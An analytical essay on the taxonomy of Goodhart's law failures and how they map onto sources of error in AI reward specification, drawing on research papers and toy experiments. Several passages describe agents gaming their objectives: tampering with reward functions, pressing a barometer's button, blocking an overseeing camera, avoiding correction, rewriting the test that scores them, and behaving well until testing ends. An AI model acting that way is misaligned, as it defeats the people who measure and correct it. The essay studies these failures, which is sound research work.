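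A mistaken belief about causes does not by itself make a failure causal. Suppose the metric and the goal both depend on X, and a regulator who overlooks X believes that the metric drives the goal. As long as the regulator only selects, high values of the metric still tend to come with high values of X, and so with high values of the goal. Once every remaining option has the same X, however, the metric and the goal are uncorrelated. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an extremal failure. If the regulator instead overlooks an intermediary, the intermediary only adds noise, which makes regressional error worse. Manheim's later post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* repeats the point that a wrong causal model can lead to regressional or extremal failure without any causal failure.

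In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal type and expected machines to avoid it easily. Ashton has since built a simple one in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*. In it, a standard off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions its current strategy would not have chosen, is misled by a variable that is correlated with its objective but does not reliably cause it. A standard on-policy algorithm, which learns only from what its current strategy does, avoids the error. This one small example shows that ordinary methods can make such errors, but not how common they are.

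### Adversarial: another agent with another goal

In the fourth type, an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's responds to how the regulator uses the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant again distinguish two forms, depending on whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive.

An agent that is offered no incentive can still exploit a selection that it knows the regulator will make. Manheim and Garrabrant name this case after Campbell's law and model it with two metrics. The regulator's metric is its goal plus an error, M_R = G_R + X. The agent chooses a metric that is its own goal multiplied by the same error, M_A = G_A × X. Suppose X is either +1 or −1 with equal odds. Options with a high M_A are good for the agent when X is +1 and bad for it when X is −1, so the metric is useless to the agent over all options. But the regulator keeps options with a high M_R, and most of these have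 X = +1. If the agent has already filled the pool with options that score high on M_A, most of those the regulator keeps will be good for the agent.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a real case from electricity markets. Some grids set prices and output with an optimization program whose criteria everybody knows. A power plant owner can therefore time maintenance so that the program sets prices in the owner's favour, as the energy company Enron legally did.

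With an incentive, the regulator adds its metric to the agent's own goal and hopes that the agent will do the work. Manheim and Garrabrant call these failures cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill, and the number of cobras increased. This is also a causal failure, because the breeders had found a cause of dead cobras that the authorities had not considered. In other cases the agent only selects. For example, a recruiter who earns a bonus for each high test score might search a huge pool of applicants and send on only the top scorers, which would make the ordinary regressional error worse.

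One test for an adversarial failure is whether it would still have happened if nobody with a different goal had known about the proxy or stood to gain from it. Noise and broken gauges would still do the same damage, but the cobra breeders would have had no reason to breed the snakes.

This problem can arise in an AI system even if no outsider is involved. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough space of options will contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, and that these have reason to behave well until testing is over. The essay therefore puts adversarial failures last in the rough order in which the four types appear as optimization gets stronger, after regressional, causal and extremal failures. In 2022, *Scaling Laws* judged the models it studied too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the trends it measured might break down once systems could do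 so.

### What the shape of the error adds

The 4/5 in the first example depended on normal noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the model M = G + error, with the error independent of the goal, and worked out what happens when the error follows other distributions. The outcome depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

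*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the same question, explains why. In a normal distribution, fewer than one per cent of the values that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. Each further step of the same size reduces the probability by a larger factor, so when the sum of two normal variables is very large, both are usually fairly large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, each further step reduces the probability by a smaller factor, and one variable usually supplies nearly all of a very large sum. If the error has the heavier tail, it therefore accounts for almost all of an extreme proxy value. For tails that fall off like exp(−x^c), the pattern changes at c = 1, the exponential distribution.

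El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the degree of divergence between proxy and goal depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. When both are normal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When the error is exponential and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the correlation becomes exactly zero past a certain threshold. This is because an exponential variable is memoryless, meaning that the expected amount by which it exceeds a level, given that it does, is the same however high the level is. Raising the threshold further therefore raises the average error but not the average goal.

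With a power-law error, whose density falls like x^−β, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the options that pass the threshold. Errors above x average x(β − 1)/(β − 2), which is about 1.67x for β = 3.5. Suppose the threshold on the proxy is 10. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Such errors average 16.7, so the proxy values of these options do too. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 15, so the proxy values of these options average 16. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher proxy values on average. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the passing options first improves and then falls back to the level of random choice.

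When the proxy's error has thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can become counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top half. With 0.99, it means keeping at least the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is normal, their rough formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays useful down to about the top two options in a hundred billion. The threshold also depends on how the goal is distributed. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law but had a thinner tail than the error, harm began only at around the top one in four million.

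All these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which commenters on the post found hard to believe. One pointed out that smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people but would no longer do so in a world full of artificial faces, and that this kind of error is nothing like random noise. The authors replied that they had set out to study the regressional case, where independence is natural, and that they considered extremal failure more important overall.

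If the error depends on the goal, even a smaller error can do more damage. A counterexample in the same discussion starts with a normal goal with variance 1 and an independent normal error with variance 4, so selecting harder on the proxy raises the expected goal without limit. Removing the error wherever the goal is more than 1 away from its mean makes the proxy more accurate. But nearly all of the proxy's extreme values then come from middling options with large errors, so even unlimited selection cannot raise the expected goal above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that maximizing the proxy can even drive the expected goal to minus infinity if the error has the thickest tail where the goal is lowest. This can happen even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

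El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose among versions of the system underestimated this effect. Over 100,000 randomly drawn versions, measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a goal value of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, because they built the simulation to be as simple as possible, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest measured value can lead to a poor result even when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.8.

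### Four grades of severity

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts such results into four outcomes, based on what happens among the top options as the proxy threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
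| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

They drop the assumption of independence and work out two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance. For a high threshold m on the proxy, the average goal is then close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With the earlier variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, this is again 0.8m. If the error tends to be high when the goal is high, with c = 1, the factor drops to about 0.71. With c = −1 it rises to 1, because the error then tends to lower the scores of options with high goal values, so an option needs a higher goal value to reach the same score. All three cases are benign because the goal keeps growing, even though its correlation with the proxy vanishes among the top options.

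In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and a heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for a high proxy therefore favours large errors, which tend to come with small goals. As the threshold m rises, the average goal shrinks towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes the error's tail and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter when b = 3 and to a sixteenth when b = 5. A lighter tail is therefore worse here, the opposite of the independent case.

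The two papers use "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called a power-law error with a bounded, independent goal "strong" because the correlation turned negative. The later paper's overview counts such cases as "weak" because the average goal only returns to its unoptimized level and doesn't approach its minimum. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" for this same outcome, ending up no better off than without selection. One commenter objected that this is where everyone starts from. The authors replied that developers first pretrain a model and then try to align it, so the outcome would be a model no more aligned than the pretrained one, which is a bad result for the company.

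The four outcomes grade how bad a failure is, and they neither add to nor replace Garrabrant's mechanisms. Independent noise alone can be benign or weak, depending on its tail. Conversely, the average goal can level off because the error is exponential or because a gauge has reached the end of its scale, and these call for different responses. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as a central question for this line of work, which has so far modelled optimization as selection. Even so, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the shape of the tail affects whether a common safeguard in training language models works.

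### Is regressional error Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart does not belong in the taxonomy. Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops being good or a regularity that collapses, and neither happens in the simple case of choosing basketball players by height. Height is an imperfect guide to skill, but selecting on it does not make it a worse one, since seven-footers still play better on average than six-footers. If "regressional Goodhart" means only that imperfect measurement leads to imperfect choices, it describes something everyone already knew. The post would reserve the term for failures "over and above" the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable.

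The post concedes that the correlation usually does fall when one looks only at the top of the range, but treats this as beside the point. It also concedes that people may underestimate how far apart the extremes of two highly correlated variables can lie, in which case the category would at least describe something surprising.

The first concession is more important than the post suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that even with normally distributed noise, the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected options goes to zero. In that sense height does stop being a good measure, because it no longer helps the coach choose among players who are all very tall.

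The results on heavy tails are a better reply to the objection because they concern the goal itself. With a power-law error, independent noise is enough to make the average goal value fall from its peak as selection continues, without a change of regime, an intervention or an adversary. This is not an obvious consequence of imperfect measurement. The objection therefore fails for heavy-tailed noise, although it succeeds for normal noise of known size, where the designer can apply the factor of 4/5 and avoid an unpleasant surprise. Designers seldom know in advance which kind of noise they have, so it makes sense to keep the category. A regressional shortfall also counts as a proxy failure in the sense used here, because the goal value is lower than the proxy suggested.

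### A category defined by who acts

The same post objects that three of the types describe statistical or causal relations, whereas the adversarial type depends on who is acting. It is hard to prove that categories defined in such different ways are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. The author later accepted the mix of definitions because no single formalism seems to capture the whole phenomenon, but still found "adversarial" very broad. It includes both outright deception and executives inflating reported earnings to increase their bonuses.

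Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge the overlap. In their account, an adversary works through the other types of failure. They note in passing that a teacher who changes grades is a causal case only if the teacher is also the regulator. If the teacher works for a regulator and has other aims, the same act is adversarial. Manheim's 2018 paper goes further. It lists four single-agent failure modes (one regressional, two extremal and one causal), none of them adversarial, and treats multi-agent failures as ways of triggering these. In a comment on the critical post, Manheim confirmed that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination.

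Fronsdal rebuilt the taxonomy as two lists for this reason. The first contains the mechanisms: regressional, extremal, and two causal ones, which differ in whether the agent or something outside it changes the environment. The second records whether a mechanism arises naively, through honest optimization of the proxy, or adversarially, through an agent that exploits the proxy for another goal. A cobra breeder would then get one label from each list, causal and adversarial.

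A failure can also involve several agents without being adversarial. Manheim models several agents that each raise the same metric, which tracks their goals only up to a limit. If the limit is 10 and three agents each add 4, none would cross it alone, but together they reach 12 and harm all their goals. Manheim calls this accidental steering. It is an extremal failure, and each agent could have tested its own contribution without finding anything wrong.

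So it is more accurate to treat "adversarial" as a second label than as a fourth mechanism. The label is still worth recording because an adversary adapts. A wind gauge that reads too low will keep doing so after the designer corrects for it, but a cobra breeder who loses one source of income will look for another flaw in the scheme.

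## Does the source of an error determine the mechanism?

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) makes the best case that the source of an error determines the mechanism. Krakovna and Kumar proposed that a designer's intention can get lost at several points on its way to a system's behaviour, and that each point has its own Goodhart mechanism. If they are right, someone who knows the source of an error can work out the mechanism without running the system. They hoped this mapping would lead to solutions for whole classes of problems, including ones nobody has met yet.

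### From wish to behaviour

The proposal builds on an earlier scheme with three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer states, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

Krakovna and Kumar add two specifications to the ideal, design and revealed ones. The model specification, between ideal and design, is the best proxy that the designer's chosen formalism allows, such as the best possible reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification, between design and revealed, is the code that actually runs, including the environment's code. There are therefore four gaps where errors can arise between the designer's intention and the system's behavior.

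| Gap | What goes wrong | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot express the wish exactly | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer writes a worse proxy than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The running code has flaws that allow tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system does not behave robustly, for example by exploring unsafely | None |

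The reason given for the regressional match is that the best available proxy usually peaks in a slightly different place from the goal, so maximizing the proxy also selects for the difference between the two.

Krakovna and Kumar discuss two cases for the extremal match. In the boat race, following the track is only a local maximum of the score. It scores higher than similar behaviour but lower than going round in circles. The designers chose the score with ordinary racing in mind, so circling lies outside the range where score and goal agree. Krakovna and Kumar call this a change of regime. They classify the other case, a side effect, as model insufficiency. If a reward ignores whether the robot breaks a vase, many outcomes tie for the highest reward, and the designer would reject most of them.

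The causal match is based on the diagram goal → proxy ← W, where W is anything that affects the proxy without going through the goal, such as the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback, the system's observations or the state of an off switch. An agent that changes W raises the proxy without affecting the goal. In Rocks and Diamonds, a simple grid world, the designer wants the agent to deliver diamonds to a goal area. An agent that alters the reward function to reward rocks as well can get more reward without delivering another diamond.

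The four gaps only partly match the three sources of error used here. Reward design corresponds to the model-design gap, and environment access mostly to the design-implementation gap, but observation limits have no gap of their own. If the reward can refer only to camera images, the error lies between ideal and model, so the proposal predicts a regressional failure. If the robot changes what the camera records, that is tampering, for which the proposal predicts a causal failure. Under the proposal, observation limits can therefore lead to either kind of failure, depending on what the robot does.

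Krakovna and Kumar were also unsure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal failures, because a poorly chosen formalism could depart systematically from the designer's wishes and cause extremal failures. They found no single place for adversarial failures, which can arise anywhere between the ideal and the implementation because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal. They also allowed that if training produces a system that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, the mismatch between that objective and the intended one can take any of the four forms.

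In a later review of the post, Krakovna still endorsed the mapping. Krakovna had hoped readers would propose other ways to match the two schemes, and took the limited response as a sign that connecting such schemes is less valuable than expected. With so little response, the lack of criticism is weak evidence that the mapping is right.

### One barometer, two learners

A direct test is to keep the flaw fixed and change the optimizer. Ashton's experiment, mentioned earlier as a rare AI example of causal failure, does this with a toy problem. A dog has to decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. Air pressure is high or low with equal odds. High pressure brings sun in the next period 90 per cent of the time, and low pressure brings rain equally often. The dog cannot sense the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is correct 90 per cent of the time.

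The dog can leave with the coat, leave without it, or wait for one period. It can also press a button on the barometer that sets the next reading to high whatever the pressure is. Waiting or pressing the button reduces its reward by 1. Leaving without the coat earns 8 in the sun and loses 8 in the rain, while leaving with it earns 4 in the rain and loses 8 in the sun.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without the coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After a press of the button, the reading carries no information about the pressure. The chance of sun is then one half, and leaving without the coat is worth nothing on average. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low can therefore expect

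½ × 5.12 + ½ × (0 − 1) = 2.06.

If a dog waits for the barometer to turn high by itself, its expected value V is 4.12, the solution to V = ½ × 5.12 + ½ × (V − 1).

Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem, ten times each, and evaluated the results over 10,000 episodes. DQN, an off-policy algorithm, learned over 100,000 practice episodes to press the button every time, with an average reward of 2.05. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned over 20,000 episodes to wait every time, with an average of 4.15. When Ashton included the pressure in the algorithms' input, DQN also learned to wait in all ten runs, so the task was not too hard for it. In a second version, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. A2C again found the best strategy in every run and averaged 3.58, while DQN pressed the button in every run and averaged 0.87.

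The reward in this task was correct. The proxy was the reading, which stood in for the coming weather. The flaw was an observation limit, since the dog saw neither the pressure nor any record of having pressed the button. Only one of the two learners with this flaw had a causal failure.

That does not yet refute the match, because the flaw could still lead to only one mechanism, causal failure, or to no failure at all. But the waiting dog also loses points. A dog that could see the pressure and waited for it to rise would average about 5.4 by the same arithmetic, and DQN achieved 5.39 when it could see the pressure. A dog that relies on the barometer averages about 4.1, because a tenth of the high readings it waits for are wrong. This is an ordinary regressional loss from selecting on a noisy measure. So the same barometer lowers the dog's average by about 1.3 points through regressional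 error when the dog selects among readings, and by about 2.1 more through causal error when the dog produces them.

Ashton tentatively attributes the difference to how the two algorithms learn. DQN stores its experiences and learns from them in batches. These records omit the previous action, so they mix genuine high readings with ones that the button produced. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current strategy. Ashton adds that the problem might disappear if the learner could see earlier states and actions, and leaves open whether A2C's success is an artefact of this environment.

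A related result suggests that this explanation may not hold in general. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when a supervisor or a fault sometimes replaces the action a learner has chosen. Earlier researchers had observed that the algorithm Sarsa takes such replacements into account while Q-learning, the method behind DQN, ignores them, and guessed that this was because Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that one on-policy version of Sarsa also ends up ignoring the replacements. That version updates its estimates with the action the learner would have chosen next, while the other version uses the action that actually took place. The optimizer clearly matters in Ashton's task, but perhaps not because DQN is off-policy.

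### One faulty reward, several agents

Rocks and Diamonds, the example that Krakovna and Kumar used for their causal match, also shows how much depends on the optimizer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version in which two tiles on the grid control the reward for rocks and for diamonds. Each setting flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. The designer wants diamonds, but at the start the settings mistakenly reward rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them. The analysis works out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

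- An agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives sets both tiles to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a new function would change its later actions, stays away from the user and the tiles and gathers rocks.
- An agent that judges its plans in the same way, but plans as if its reward function would never change, has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. It gathers diamonds as the designer intended.

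The flaw is the same in all three cases, but only the first outcome is a clear causal failure. The agent that gathers rocks doesn't change the settings and follows a reward that was wrong from the start, although Everitt and colleagues count avoiding correction as a form of tampering.

The second and third agents evaluate outcomes with the same function and differ only in how they predict their own future behaviour, yet one delivers rocks and the other diamonds. The first agent arguably pursues a different objective, so comparing it with either of the others may involve a change in the reward as well as the optimizer.

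Trained agents show a similar but less clean contrast. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined a task on a four-by-four grid in which an agent earns a reward for a delivery while a camera watches. The agent can push a box in front of the camera and then collect the reward twice. In the original study's released data, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5 per cent of cases. A second agent was trained to look only a short way ahead and to seek the approval of an overseer who considered the long-term consequences. It never blocked the camera and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. The camera was equally easy to block in both cases. But the second method changed the training signal as well as the planning horizon, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the optimizer from that of a better reward.

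### One mess sensor, four failures

None of these experiments shows a single flaw causing divergence through all four mechanisms, but the office robot example can. Suppose the designer measures cleanliness by how much light the floor reflects, because clean floors shine. The sensor's one flaw is that it responds to shine rather than dirt.

Under mild selection, the designer lets fifty robots clean for a week each and keeps the one with the highest reading. Sunlight also affects the readings, so a sunny week probably accounts for part of the winner's score. In this regressional failure, the designer gets a good robot but a slightly inflated forecast.

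Under strong selection, a program tries ten million cleaning routines and keeps the highest-scoring one. One of them spreads a thin film of dirty water that reflects more light than any clean, dry floor. This failure is extremal because shine and cleanliness went together on all the floors the designer had seen, but none of those floors was wet. More selection pressure does not always lead to an extremal failure. If none of the routines can wet the floor, the program only selects harder for sunlight, and the result depends on how common extreme glare is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that selecting on a proxy remains useful when the noise is normal, but that noise with a heavy enough tail can undo the gain.

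A robot with a headlamp can intervene on the sensor directly, without searching for unusual floors. It can point the lamp at the sensor and get the maximum reading while the floor stays as it was. This is a causal failure by Garrabrant's test, because if the designer instead selected floors that happened to read high without a lamp, most of them would be fairly clean.

Finally, suppose that a cleaning firm operates the robot and the designer pays the firm according to the reading. The firm finds that it earns more by using a cheap gloss spray than by cleaning. The spray works through a causal path, as adversarial failures often do. But unlike a film of water, the firm has an interest in the payment, so it has a reason to look for another trick if the designer bans the spray.

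A sensor that detected dirt would remove the divergence between proxy and goal in all four stories, so the sorting rule classifies them all as observation limits. The stories differ in the number of options, the actions available and the interests of whoever did the cleaning. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise point out that the effect of mistaken beliefs about causes depends on whether the regulator selects or intervenes.

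Someone who thinks the source does determine the mechanism could argue that the sensor really has four flaws, each with its own mechanism: it is sensitive to sunlight, wet floors mislead it, nothing shields it from lamps, and gloss raises its reading. But a designer could write this list only by first imagining what an optimizer might do, so the description of the source would already contain the mechanism. The same is true of one of the reasons for error in Mateusz's typology, which covers agents that learned a correct causal model but failed to foresee what their own intervention would do to it. Placing a case in this category does suggest a causal failure, but only because its definition includes an intervention.

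The mess sensor is an invented case, so it can show that one source is compatible with four mechanisms, but not how often each occurs.

### One mechanism, several sources

The match also has to work in the other direction, from mechanism to source. Krakovna and Kumar attribute extremal failures to the gap between the best available proxy and the one the designer wrote, but it is easy to find extremal failures that come from other sources.

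Manheim and Garrabrant, for example, describe a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for. Someone with exactly the right rule for acting on wind speed could still go wrong in a storm because the gauge's reading would be wrong. Under the sorting rule, this is an observation limit.

Some hand-written rewards do fit the match. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated motorway on which a trained program controlled some of the cars and the rest drove as people do. The true objective was mainly a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small models learned to merge from the slip road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Traffic on the main road flowed freely, so the average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped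 cars never arrived. A higher average speed goes with a shorter average commute as long as every car keeps moving, but not once some cars stop permanently.

The designer of a learned reward doesn't write a formula for it. Pan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents played Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge for a reward that a trained network predicted. When the researchers stopped updating the network but kept training the agents, the predicted score ended up high and the actual score low. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes the same pattern for learned and hand-written rewards. The proxy and true reward rise together, and then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

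Such a curve suggests an extremal failure but does not prove one, since heavy-tailed noise can also make the goal rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also expected causal failures to produce curves much like those of regressional ones in its own data. It is therefore reasonable to call the Atari cases extremal, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

The clearest counterexample to the match between source and mechanism is a bug. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how, in 1997, a researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design mechanisms for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. A design scored well if it put little force on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These designs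 created forces too large for the computer to store, so the numbers rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score.

The designer's objective was sound and the error was in the running code, so if the source of an error determined the mechanism, this failure would be causal. But the evolved designs moved into a range of forces where the calculation no longer worked, without altering the code or the score, which makes the failure extremal. It also fails Garrabrant's test for a causal failure, because anyone choosing the best-scoring designs from a random pool would have picked the same kind.

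Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, offer a formal reason to expect such crossings. They treat a misspecified reward, a broken sensor and a hijacked reward channel as one mathematical problem. Their examples include the boat race and a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. In each state s, a function C turns the true reward into the observed one:

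observed reward = C_s(true reward).

C leaves the reward unchanged where it is sound. In the shower, it returns the maximum regardless of the true reward. A learner that receives only the observed reward has no information about why that reward is too high in some states. Its behaviour can depend on how many such states there are, how easily it can reach them and how it searches, but not on which part of the design was at fault.

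They also ran a small experiment that kept the flaw fixed. On a grid, four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. Another agent picked at random among the tiles with an observed reward of at least 0.8. It had a similar observed reward, 0.915, but a true reward of 0.765, with large differences between runs. When the grid had only one good tile, this agent's true reward fell to 0.049, still above Q-learning's 0.009, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.378. Milder optimization still helped with one good tile, but less than when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one.

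The formalism assumes that C stays fixed, so an agent can seek out states where the reward is already wrong but cannot make the reward wrong by its own actions. It therefore leaves out the kind of tampering for which the causal match is most plausible.

### What survives of the match

Tampering requires intervention. Everitt and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to make this precise. An agent can have a reason to influence its reward function only if a chain of causes leads from its actions to that function and on to its reward. If a designer only chooses among finished robots and no robot can affect the scoring program, no such chain exists, so the designer can rule out tampering.

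The converse does not hold. Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can show that an agent has no such reason, but never that it has one. The agent that gathered diamonds could have stepped on the tiles but had no reason to. Opportunity is not enough for simpler exploits either. In the Atari game Riverraid, only some of the agents that Pan and colleagues trained exploited a bug that froze their plane safely at the start of a level. A causal failure is therefore more likely, but not certain, when a system can reach its own reward process.

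The causal match also holds partly by definition. Tampering is something a system does, whereas a programmer could find a flaw in the implementation before the system runs. By labelling the design-implementation gap "tampering problems", Krakovna and Kumar select only the flaws that an agent exploits by intervening. Feldt's overflow error belongs to the same gap but does not fit the label.

There are also hints of looser links. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards and sorted them by the kind of error. Four rewards had the right ingredients with the wrong weights, and the true reward dropped in one of them. Another four replaced one quantity with another, such as commute time with speed, and the true reward dropped in three. The last reward covered only part of the road, and the true reward dropped there too. These results show whether a reward failed, not by which mechanism, and nine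 constructed cases cannot establish rates. Whether a reward counts as a failure also depends on the optimizer. Pan and colleagues count one Atari reward with wrong weights as harmless, but with longer training on it, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

The source of an error and the mechanism of divergence, then, do not determine each other. This establishes the weakest of the three strengths of orthogonality, a difference in meaning. It also shows slightly more than that, because two questions can differ in meaning even when the answer to one always determines the answer to the other.

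The examples don't show that every combination of source and mechanism can occur. Three sources and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, and the examples cover seven. The mess sensor covers the four that involve observation limits, the motorway and the overflow error add two extremal cases, and tampering in Rocks and Diamonds adds a causal one. Some of these seven rely on an invented office.

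Statistical independence between source and mechanism is even further from being established, because the cases so far are toy problems and anecdotes that people recorded because they were striking. The little evidence available counts against independence. If tampering can happen only where a system's actions can affect its reward process, causal failures should make up a larger share of the errors that come from environment access than of other errors.

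## What happens when the two lists are crossed in a table?

The examples so far leave five of the twelve combinations empty. Reward design has no regressional, causal or adversarial example, and environment access has no regressional or adversarial one. Filling these cells requires a rule for choosing the mechanism as well as the source, because many failures show signs of more than one mechanism.

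The row still depends on the repair. For the column, it helps to check for the mechanisms in a fixed order: adversarial, then causal (by Garrabrant's test of picking out cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them), then extremal. Whatever is left is regressional. The regressional column has to come last because every inexact proxy has some regressional error and would otherwise fit there.

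In the table, "documented" means somebody has reported the failure happening in the world or in a running program, and "constructed" means the example is only an illustration.

| Source of error | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation limits | Documented: a simulated dog relies on a barometer that is wrong a tenth of the time | Constructed: a wind gauge reads too low in a storm. Documented: a network overfits ten data points | Constructed: the robot closes its eyes. Documented: the dog presses the barometer's button | Documented: executives inflate earnings statements |
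| Reward design | Constructed: a designer keeps the best of 100 answers, judged by a noisy reward model | Documented: the boat circles in the lagoon | Constructed: the robot pours bleach down the drain. Documented: an image translator hides a photo inside a map | Documented: executives sacrifice later profits for this year's bonus |
| Environment access | Constructed: a robot strays through an unlocked door into a clean corridor | Documented: aircraft brakes overflow the simulator's numbers | Documented: a model rewrites the test that scores it | Documented: a power company times its maintenance to move prices |

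### Filling the cells

Two of the observation entries come from Ashton's barometer. One learner lost points because of the instrument's ordinary errors, and the other lost more by pressing the instrument's button. The wind gauge is a textbook illustration, whereas Fronsdal's small network is a recorded extremal case. The network kept improving on its ten training points while getting worse on new ones. More data would have given it better information about the underlying line, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* counts many cases of overfitting as extremal.

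*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* offers a better attested example of an adversarial failure than the usual cobra bounty, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe only as a supposed event. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae and other large corporations paid executives bonuses for reporting higher earnings. Executives responded by inflating their earnings statements and by making decisions that brought short-term gains at the expense of long-term profits. These two responses belong in different rows. The board needs more accurate accounts to stop the inflated statements, but even perfect accounts would not stop the short-term decisions, because the bonus formula rewards this year's earnings regardless of later ones.

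The only example of reward design with regressional error is a constructed one, though the situation is ordinary. Suppose a designer generates 100 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. As in the earlier example, true quality has variance 4 and the model's error has variance 1, both normal and independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, and the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer therefore scores about 5.6 above average, but its expected quality is only four fifths of that, about 4.5, which is 1.1 points below its score.

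The bleach example covers two cells, because Amodei and colleagues also imagined that the robot might use more bleach than it needs. Overuse is an extremal failure, because bleach goes with cleanliness only up to a point. Pouring bleach away is a causal failure, because someone who only picked out the days with the heaviest bleach use would still find days with a lot of cleaning.

One case of reward design with causal failure, included in a collection by Dharna and colleagues, involves CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photos into maps and back, and rewarded it when the final photo matched the original. It learned to hide the details of the photo in the map as a faint, high-frequency signal. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the reconstruction, although the map showed only plain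 grey at that spot.

The photos were supposed to match because the translator had learned what roofs and roads look like. Instead, the hidden signal produced the match, much as a lamp under a thermometer produces a high reading. The fault was in the reward, because a proper map cannot hold all the details of a photo, and a translator that made proper maps would always have scored worse than one that hid those details in the map. This is a better classification than an observation limit, even though people did not notice the signal and the network that checked the maps did not detect it at first.

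Tampering belongs in the cell that combines environment access with causal failure. Besides models that overwrite their own evaluation functions, Manheim mentions a program that deleted the file containing the output it was supposed to match.

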